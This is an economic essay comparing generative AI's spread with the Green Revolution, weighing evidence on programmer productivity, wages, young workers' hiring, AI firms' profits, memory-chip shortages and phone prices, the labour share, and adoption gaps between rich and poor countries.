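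| Measure of output | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The first row probably exaggerates how much more work programmers did, because an AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. But even commits rose by 180 percent while releases rose by only 30 percent. (The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because, as Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains, they cannot release software themselves.)

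Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI's output can replace this work, of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. At that elasticity, if code and human checking matter equally to the finished product, doubling the code without adding any checking gives only 21 percent more finished software. Even an unlimited amount of code gives only 26 percent more, whereas doubling both would double the output.

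Extra code is of limited use if nobody has time to check whether it works. Human review and judgement are therefore a scarce complement to AI coding tools, much as irrigated land was to high-yielding crop varieties.

Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may not be very good, or people may not have discovered them yet.

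Unlike land, judgement is something AI may be able to supply in part. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests checked by automated reviewers rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent over the study period. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, but fewer than a quarter let AI write review comments on its own.

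It is too early to say how well AI reviewers do this job. Developers at the company did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. If AI reviewers prove good enough, experienced programmers will lose much of the advantage of being scarce. Owners of irrigated land in the 1970s did not face this risk, because adding more irrigated land was expensive.

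### Do beginners gain more than experts?

AI should help beginners catch up if it mainly supplies knowledge they lack, but it should help experts more if people need experience to use it well. Two well-known experiments with older AI systems give conflicting evidence on which group gains more.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who worked with an AI assistant and found that the least experienced gained most. We would expect this where many customers have the same problems, because a beginner who follows a good suggestion can give much the same answer as an expert.

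Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on much less routine work. They studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months, giving a random subset an AI business adviser. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

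The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it. Of ten suggestions, two might suit a particular shop and one might damage it, and the more successful owners were presumably better at telling them apart. Similarly, a farmer without reliable water could lose money on the same seed and fertilizer that made a neighbour richer.

A stronger model might give bad advice less often, or explain more clearly when its advice applies. It would also need information about the owner's customers, debts and competitors, which the owner may not think to mention. The Kenyan result is therefore good evidence that equal access does not guarantee equal gains, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be with today's AI.

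Newer evidence from programming is mixed. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier study of a coding assistant at three companies found that less-experienced developers were more likely to use it and gained more. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects among less active developers, but these may include experienced programmers who write little code, and they found no clear difference by seniority. They cite a 2026 study in *Science* in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers, and a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers working on open-source projects were 19 percent slower with AI.

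The age of the code may explain some of this disagreement. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. Long-serving programmers often maintain old code, so researchers could mistake the difficulty of the code for an effect of experience.

Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* describes research by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar on two earlier changes in American work. Factories in the early 20th century needed skills that farm labourers already had, so workers moved into factory work quickly and pay did not become much more unequal. Computers required more education, so the change was slower and mostly benefited younger people. The researchers think it is too early to say which of these changes AI will resemble.

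### Faster work, same pay

Even if AI makes workers more productive, their pay may not rise. Hired labourers in India received only a small part of the value of the extra harvest, and workers in Denmark who used chatbots seem to have received even less.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. The study also found no effect among daily users or those who reported large productivity gains.

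Many of these workers saved time. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research, reports that where employers encouraged chatbots and provided the tools and training, 93 percent of workers used them. Nearly one in five saved more than an hour on the days they used them. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and 98 percent said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

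This does not necessarily mean employers kept the gain. An hour saved on writing emails may go into work that brings in little extra money, leaving little to share. Pay may also take longer than two years to adjust, as farm wages in north India seem to have done after the new seeds arrived. The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents that could do long tasks alone came into wide use, so they are evidence more about chatbots than about the AI firms use now.

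Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. AI may have helped them do jobs they previously lacked the knowledge for, but people often change jobs because they have found one that pays more. Comparing them with people who changed occupation without using AI would be more informative.

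### Fewer jobs for young workers?

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to follow firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 divided by 110 is 0.81).

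Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed, and base pay did not fall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it more to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from books and written procedures more easily than knowledge learned from practice. Much of what a new graduate has to offer is the first kind, while experienced workers also have the second. If this is right, AI may help a beginner who has a job while making employers less willing to hire the next one. A study of productivity inside a firm would miss the effect on hiring because it only includes people the firm has hired.

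Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But it grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

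Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but AI does not seem to be the cause. Firms that had encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at much the same rate as other firms.

This is important evidence, but comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss effects that spread through the market. When some farmers grew HYVs, the price of grain fell for their neighbours too. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, the rival may stop hiring even though it doesn't use AI. Firms might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to use AI soon. Neither effect is likely to have been very large in Denmark by the end of 2024, but both may matter more now.

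In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government survey to check whether graduates aged 22 to 25 had more trouble than usual finding work in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among them did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. This was still true when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

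Both American studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop is missing from the count of young programmers but is not unemployed. A rise in unemployment of a percentage point or so might also be hard to detect in a survey that reaches a limited number of recent graduates. The evidence suggests that young people are finding fewer openings in some occupations, probably in part because of AI, but not that large numbers of them are out of work.

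### When AI does the whole task

The comparison between AI and the seeds is weakest on labour. HYVs made each hectare more productive, but the bigger crop usually took more work to plant, weed and harvest, so landless families could gain from the extra work.

AI agents can do the work themselves. A programmer can describe a bug to an agent, leave it to find the cause and write a fix, and come back to a finished pull request. Someone still has to review the result, but the job may need fewer people. The nearest equivalent in the Green Revolution is farm machinery, which helped reduce the total work on Colombia's rice farms even as the harvest grew.

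A farmer could buy seeds without buying machines, but the same AI product can either help a worker or replace one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66 percent of the firms using AI used it only to assist people with their tasks, and just 2 percent said it had reduced employment. But firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or had invested more in changing how they operated, were more likely to report job cuts. Few firms had gone that far by January 2026, so the 2 percent figure may be a poor guide to what will happen as more do.

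Jobs don't necessarily disappear when each worker produces more. If AI doubles what a programmer can do, a company needs half as many programmers for the same amount of software, but it will keep them all if customers want twice as much. Demand for software, design or legal advice may grow more as prices fall than demand for rice did, although there is little sign of this in the app marketplaces so far.

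Firms that stop hiring beginners may also run short of people who can check what AI produces. Experienced workers retire, and their replacements have usually learned to recognise bad work by doing the simpler jobs that firms now give to AI. A firm has little reason to pay for that training if it can hire experienced people from its competitors. If most firms reason this way, there could be far fewer people able to do this checking in ten years, and those who remain could charge a great deal for it, unless AI can by then reliably check its own work.

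## AI's owners and customers: prices, profits and the labour share

Farmers could replant HYV wheat without paying for it again, but companies that use the strongest AI models pay for each use. They usually pay by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and they lose access if they stop paying.

An open-weight model is the nearest thing in AI to free seed. Its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, so others can copy and run it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest models that companies sell. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, even the open models that could run on a consumer graphics card in 2025 lagged by a year or less.

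Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips, much as growing the new wheat took water. NVIDIA supplies most AI chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers share open-weight models. The main chip supplier would then own something like the seed bank, although people who have already downloaded a model could keep using it.

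### Where a customer's dollar goes

When a business pays for AI, the money goes first to the company that developed the model. That company pays data centre owners for computing power, and they buy chips. The table compares profits at the two ends of this chain.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (chips), three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
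| Anthropic (models), first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion profit, leaving out staff pay in shares and some other costs |
| OpenAI (models), 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss |

NVIDIA therefore kept 67 cents of every dollar of sales as operating profit, and its revenue was about double that of a year earlier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic kept about 10 cents on the dollar by the adjusted measure in the table. Without those adjustments, it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The OpenAI figures come from leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarise in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half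 of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre. If Anthropic's computing bill divides the same way, about 39 cents of that dollar goes to equipment. If NVIDIA supplied all of it at its usual margin, it would make about 26 cents of profit. The real figure must be lower, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, and the bill also covers electricity and the data-centre owners' profit. But the chip supplier may well earn more from the sale than the company that sells the model.

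Data-centre owners' earnings from AI are harder to determine because the largest owners, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, run AI alongside much older businesses. They have some bargaining power as buyers, since a small group of very large data-centre companies provided $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales. Anthropic's customers are less concentrated. Its five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 11,900 customers that each spent more than $100,000 a year provided 74 percent of revenue over the previous year.

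The contracts between these companies also divide the risk unevenly. Anthropic has agreed to computing deals worth $630 billion, though *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. It must pay 70 percent of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the computers. That is more than twelve times its revenue in the year to September 2026. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic is much like a tenant farmer on a fixed rent, who keeps the extra income from a good harvest but owes the same rent after a bad one.

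### How fast prices are falling

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling very quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token of models with equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In an earlier analysis of six tests, Epoch AI found that the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

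Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of about five to ten a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a fall of about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or about threefold a year on average. Du also estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. The estimates probably differ mostly because they define the price differently. A cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model in 2023, so the price of a cheap model falls more slowly than the price of doing what the 2023 model did.

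The newest models are not reliably getting cheaper. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared list prices in May and found that Google's had been roughly tripling each year. OpenAI's price for its leading model had fallen and then risen again, while Anthropic's had stayed level or come down.

The price per token can also be misleading, because many recent models use more tokens by reasoning at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes progress in AI persistently expensive for users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given level of ability still falls fast. These claims can both be right, because a customer who is satisfied with what AI could do last year soon pays very little, while one who always needs the strongest model may pay more each year.

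### When customers collect the gain

In the supply-and-demand model from the first section, buyers receive the share e / (e + n) of a cost saving, so they gain most when sellers can easily expand supply. If e is 4 and n is 1, buyers get 80 percent of the saving. Sellers can expand supply fairly easily for older levels of AI ability, because any company with chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. If one charges much more than its costs, a competitor can undercut it.

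In the economic model, nobody charges for the technology, so it applies less well to the strongest AI models. Their price depends on how good the customer's next-best choice is. Suppose the strongest AI model saves a firm $100 on a piece of work, while an open-weight model saves $70 and costs $5 to run. The firm can be $65 better off without the strongest model, so its owner can charge at most $35. If no other AI model could do the work, the owner could charge almost the full $100. If the open-weight model saved $95, the owner could charge only $10.

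Open-weight models can therefore benefit firms that never use them, by limiting what other developers charge. The closer open-weight models are to the strongest models, the more of the gain customers keep. If their developers stopped publishing the weights, or fell years behind, more of the gain would go to the owners of the leading models.

A firm that buys AI may not keep its savings for long either. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return at half the cost, competition will tend to lower the price, as it did for rice in Colombia. A firm with few competitors has less reason to cut its prices.

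### What free tools are worth

Many people use AI without paying, so sales figures don't include what they gain. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this gain in a 2025 article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans in an online survey how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million regular users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024.

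This is a reasonable way to value something that has no price, but the answer is very uncertain. People often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a few very high answers can raise the average a lot. People were also asked about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student may want $98 to be the only one without it, but might ask for much less if everyone had to stop. The total also does not show who benefits. Poor families gained most from cheap rice, but there is no particular reason to expect the same from AI.

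### Writers and translators

Cheaper AI lowers the price of work that competes with it. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the hiring website Upwork whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing and proofreading, with other freelancers there, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The exposed group got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest. These effects are small, but they come from the first few months of a much weaker AI than today's.

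In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 of its members. Of the translators who replied, 36 percent had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their earnings. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are probably too high for translators in general.

A translator can use AI too, but gains only if costs fall by more than the price, as Evenson found for farmers. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document that takes two hours, and AI cuts the time to one hour. The translator then earns $60 an hour instead of $50 if clients pay $60 for the document, but only $40 an hour if they pay $40. Even at $60, the translator needs 67 percent more documents to match their previous total earnings, and clients may not have that many.

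### Memory chips and cheap phones

Memory is currently the part of AI that most resembles irrigated land. AI data centres need large amounts of the same types of memory chip that phones and computers use. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December forecast by the market research company IDC, which says that AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the available capacity.

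The effect on price depends on how quickly factories can make more. Suppose AI raises demand for memory by 40 percent at the old price. If the factories are full, the elasticity of supply, e, might be only 0.2. With the elasticity of demand, n, at 0.6, the price would rise by 50 percent (40 ÷ 0.8). Once new factories raise e to 1.4, the price would be only 20 percent above its old level (40 ÷ 2). Until then, the companies that already own memory factories receive the difference between the two prices on each unit they sell.

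IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, partly because new capacity will probably go to AI first. Gangwar mentions reports that it could last until 2029 or 2030. Irrigation took much longer than that to reach most of the land that lacked it. The supply of AI chips themselves is less fixed. NVIDIA's revenue doubled in a year while its gross margin rose only from 73.4 to 74.8 percent, which suggests that it mostly sold more or better chips rather than charging more for the same ones. NVIDIA expects the margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, possibly because it too has to pay more for memory.

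People who want a cheap phone are already paying for the shortage. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to memory costs. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. Part of the increase comes from a change in which phones people buy. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that when the cheapest models disappear, the average goes up even if no other phone changes price.

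| Smartphones shipped worldwide (millions) | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 | 180 |
| $200 or more | 734 | 773 |
| Total | 1,267 | 953 |

On these figures, the whole decline is in phones under $200. Some of those phones will have moved into the second row because their prices rose, but their buyers will have to pay more or keep an old phone. The same is happening to computers. IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7 percent in 2027, and Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that the shortage is pushing affordable machines out of the market.

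Phone buyers lose because AI companies are outbidding them for something they both need. People who cannot afford a phone cannot use a free chatbot on one, so the shortage may exclude some of those who would gain most from cheap AI.

### Less than half for employees

Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure alone doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

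It also doesn't mean that pay fell. Newsroom America's *US Compensation Costs Rise 0.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that employers' pay and benefit costs rose by 3.4 percent in the year to September. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) shows that corporate earnings rose much faster, by 23 percent. Labourers in Ferozepur had a similar experience when farmers there switched to HYVs.

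The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter and 52.7 percent in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve pointed out that this share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was more than 20 years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the decline. Economists have blamed it on factories moving abroad, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growing dominance of a few large firms, but they disagree on how much each contributed.

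AI could still explain part of the most recent fall, most directly through the profits of the companies that supply it. NVIDIA's quarterly operating profit rose by $41.5 billion in a year, or $166 billion at an annual rate, while all US corporate earnings rose by about $830 billion. NVIDIA alone may therefore account for as much as a fifth of the increase. In an economy of about $33 trillion, adding $166 billion of profit and no pay would lower the labour share by about a quarter of a percentage point. These estimates are rough, because NVIDIA sells all over the world and the national accounts measure profit differently from company reports.

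Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so as companies buy more of them, depreciation makes up more of the total. That lowers the labour share without making anyone richer.

AI might also lower the labour share by replacing workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain that a new technology raises wages if employers want more labour at the old wage and lowers them if employers want less. When wages fall, the owners of capital gain, even if they did nothing to bring the technology about. There is little evidence so far that AI has had this effect. Chatbots made no measurable difference to pay in Denmark. In the United States, the clearest sign of lower demand for labour is that hiring of young workers has fallen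 in some occupations, but these workers earn too little to change the national labour share by much.

Pay has lagged behind productivity, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation. On these figures, less than a third of the productivity gain reached workers. A single year can be unusual, and the two numbers use different measures of inflation, but such a lag can last for decades. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how output per worker rose for decades in Britain's Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, catching up only after the middle of the 19th century.

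If AI were an important cause, we would expect the labour share to fall most in the industries that use it most. There is slight evidence of this in the official figures. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year, and labour costs per unit of output rose by 5.2 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for all non-farm businesses. The productivity gains must therefore have come from other industries. These include software, finance and professional services, where AI is most widely used, but also shops, restaurants and builders, so a proper test would need separate figures for each industry from before and after it adopted AI.

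## AI across countries: adoption, local fit and the proposal for a public programme

Most of the evidence on AI so far has come from the United States and Denmark, where nearly everyone has electricity, an internet connection and a chatbot that works in their language. AI reached poorer countries faster than the new wheat and rice reached most of Africa. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its release in November 2022. But those countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, and people in low-income countries still hardly use it.

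### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and compares the "Global North" (roughly the rich countries) with the "Global South". The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

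| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed.

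A person counts as a user after asking a single question, so these figures don't measure how much people use AI. Microsoft bases them on data from its own products, which it adjusts for the devices people own and for internet access. The estimates are probably less reliable where most people go online by phone.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) measures Claude use, adjusted for each country's working-age population. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top 20 countries' share of this use rose from 45 to 48 percent. Within the United States, the top five states' share fell from 30 to 24 percent. American states share a main language, a payment system and much the same internet service, so it is not surprising that AI spreads more evenly among them than among countries.

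Claude is only one product, and programmers make up an unusually large share of its users. In middle-income countries, IT workers account for 48 percent of its use and teachers for 24 percent, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*. That analysis leaves out low-income countries because it had too few observations from them.

ChatGPT has more users, and the World Bank has adoption figures for every income group, although they are from April 2025. On average, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries had. Among middle-income countries, the share was 4.7 percent in the poorer group and 5.8 percent in the richer (upper-middle-income) one. The upper-middle-income figure probably understates overall AI use, because that group includes China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT and people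 use Chinese models.

The gap in AI use between countries is smaller among firms than among individuals. About 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. But these figures exclude informal businesses, where most Indians work, and the gap is wider for more advanced uses.

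OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that even among the 70 or so countries where people use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its more advanced reasoning per person as others. Income alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI wants governments as customers, so it has an interest in warning them about falling behind.

### Connections, phones and skills

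African farmers got less from the Green Revolution partly because they lacked irrigation and good roads, and partly because breeders had not worked on their crops. AI use could lag for similar reasons, either because people lack what they need to use it or because the available AI doesn't suit them.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much internet access matters for AI use. About 90 percent of people in the Global North are online, compared with 66 percent in the Global South. In the South, 15.4 percent of people use AI, or about 23 percent of those online. If internet access there rose to the Northern level and the same share of people online used AI, total use would rise to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the gap with the North.

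This is probably too optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling than those already online. Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use, so part of the relationship comes from the method.

The World Bank's ChatGPT figures count only people who are already online, so internet access can't explain the differences between countries. Anthropic's January 2026 report says differences in use are "well-explained by GDP per capita", though *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. Even if Anthropic is right, people in richer countries have better phones, more schooling and more office jobs, and more of them speak languages that AI handles well, so we can't tell from a correlation with income which of these matters most.

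In sub-Saharan Africa, many people lack several of these things at once. Some 900 million people there are offline. In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet connection. About 89 percent of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, so a text chatbot would be little use to them. Some services instead give spoken advice over an ordinary phone call, which also helps people whose mobile phone is not a smartphone.

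The region also has 18 percent of the world's population but only 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity. The shortage probably matters less to individual users than the lack of connections, because a farmer in Malawi can get an answer from a data centre on another continent, whereas an irrigation canal has to reach the field.

### Models made for somewhere else

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to learn from. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that countries where people mainly speak such languages, including Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. This suggests that language itself affects adoption, although these countries may differ in other ways that the adjustment misses.

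The gap between a model's performance in English and in another language can close quickly, as it did for Japanese. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the model behind early ChatGPT scored about 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 89 and 80 percent. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87 percent) than in English (85 percent).

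The share of people in Japan using AI rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. It rose even more in South Korea, where use of ChatGPT surged after GPT-5 improved its Korean. The models' better language skills were probably one reason, but the models also improved in other ways, and Japan introduced new policies to encourage AI.

Japanese is a poor guide to what will happen with Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, because Japan has a huge amount of digital text and many customers who can pay. Microsoft also reports that models have improved on a version of the test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but it gives only the average. If a model scored 90 percent in 13 of the languages and 62 percent in Yoruba, the average would still be 88 percent. Many African languages are not in the test.

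A model can also use the right language and still give advice suited to another place, just as maize can resist an American pest but not a Kenyan one. The World Bank describes an AI tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in richer countries. A British model for assessing patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different.

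The two causes can be hard to separate. An AI system that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage rejected more than 20 percent of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training photographs. A clinic could buy better lamps, or a developer could retrain the model on pictures from such clinics. If lamps are cheap, it makes sense to start with them.

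AI is also less useful where fewer people work in offices. A chatbot is unlikely to replace a labourer who harvests rice by hand, but it is also little help to them. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The share of jobs in which people could make good use of AI is also lower in developing countries.

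### When cheap labour loses its price

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI could make some countries poorer even if everyone in them can use it. It could do this by worsening their terms of trade, the price of their exports relative to their imports. Many developing countries export goods and services that are cheap because wages are low. If AI can do the same work for less, the price of those exports will fall.

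Suppose a country sells a million hours of call-centre work a year at $6 an hour and spends the $6 million on imported medicine and machinery. An AI agent then becomes able to handle the same calls for $4 an hour. The country has to match that price to keep the work, so it earns $4 million and can import a third less. Its foreign customers save the other $2 million.

Upland rice growers in Colombia lost in a similar way when the price of rice fell, but the families who bought the cheaper rice lived in the same country. The government could in principle have taxed those who gained to compensate those who lost. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments mostly care about their own citizens.

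They make the same argument about countries that export raw materials. In their simplest model, these countries receive a fixed fraction of the world's output. Suppose the fraction is 20 percent and output is 100. If a technology that needs fewer raw materials raises output to 110 but reduces the fraction to 15 percent, the exporters get 16.5 instead of 20, although the world is richer.

Workers in the exporting country can use AI too. If it lets the call-centre workers handle twice as many calls, each can earn $8 an hour at the lower price, before paying for the AI. But unless customers want more calls, there will be work for only half as many people, and the country will still earn $4 million. The country gains only if lower prices bring in a lot more business.

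India will be an important test because it is the world's largest exporter of IT services. Anthropic's *India Brief Economic Index* reports that the country accounts for 5.8 percent of all Claude use, second only to the United States. Its programmers are therefore learning to use a technology that could lower the price of their work.

So far there is little sign of the large losses that Korinek and Stiglitz feared. The World Bank finds that AI is not yet replacing many jobs in most developing countries, and that employment there has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But it sees growing pressure on countries that rely on call centres and back-office work.

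Employment figures also don't count jobs a country never gets. India and the Philippines built large industries doing office work for foreign companies, and a poorer country that hoped to follow them may find that AI now does that work. Korinek and Stiglitz raise a similar concern about factories. They published in 2021, before ChatGPT, and stress how uncertain AI's effects are, so their argument is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

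### Where experts are scarce

The World Bank is more optimistic, because many poor countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training more can take a generation. A moderately good AI tool could be worth much more to someone whose nearest specialist is a day's journey away than to a patient who can see one the same day.

Some results are encouraging. Rori, an AI maths tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. That is a very large effect for the price, but researchers usually define a year of learning as what pupils normally learn in a year, which may not be much in a struggling school.

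A randomised trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya tested PROMPTS, a chatbot for mothers. Mothers with access to it learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. This is good evidence that the chatbot changed what mothers did, but it doesn't show whether they or their babies were healthier as a result.

Other results show only that a tool works, without showing whether it leaves anyone better off. An Indian app that screens for tuberculosis by listening to people's coughs correctly flagged nine in ten cases, but patients will benefit only if they can then get a proper test and treatment. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

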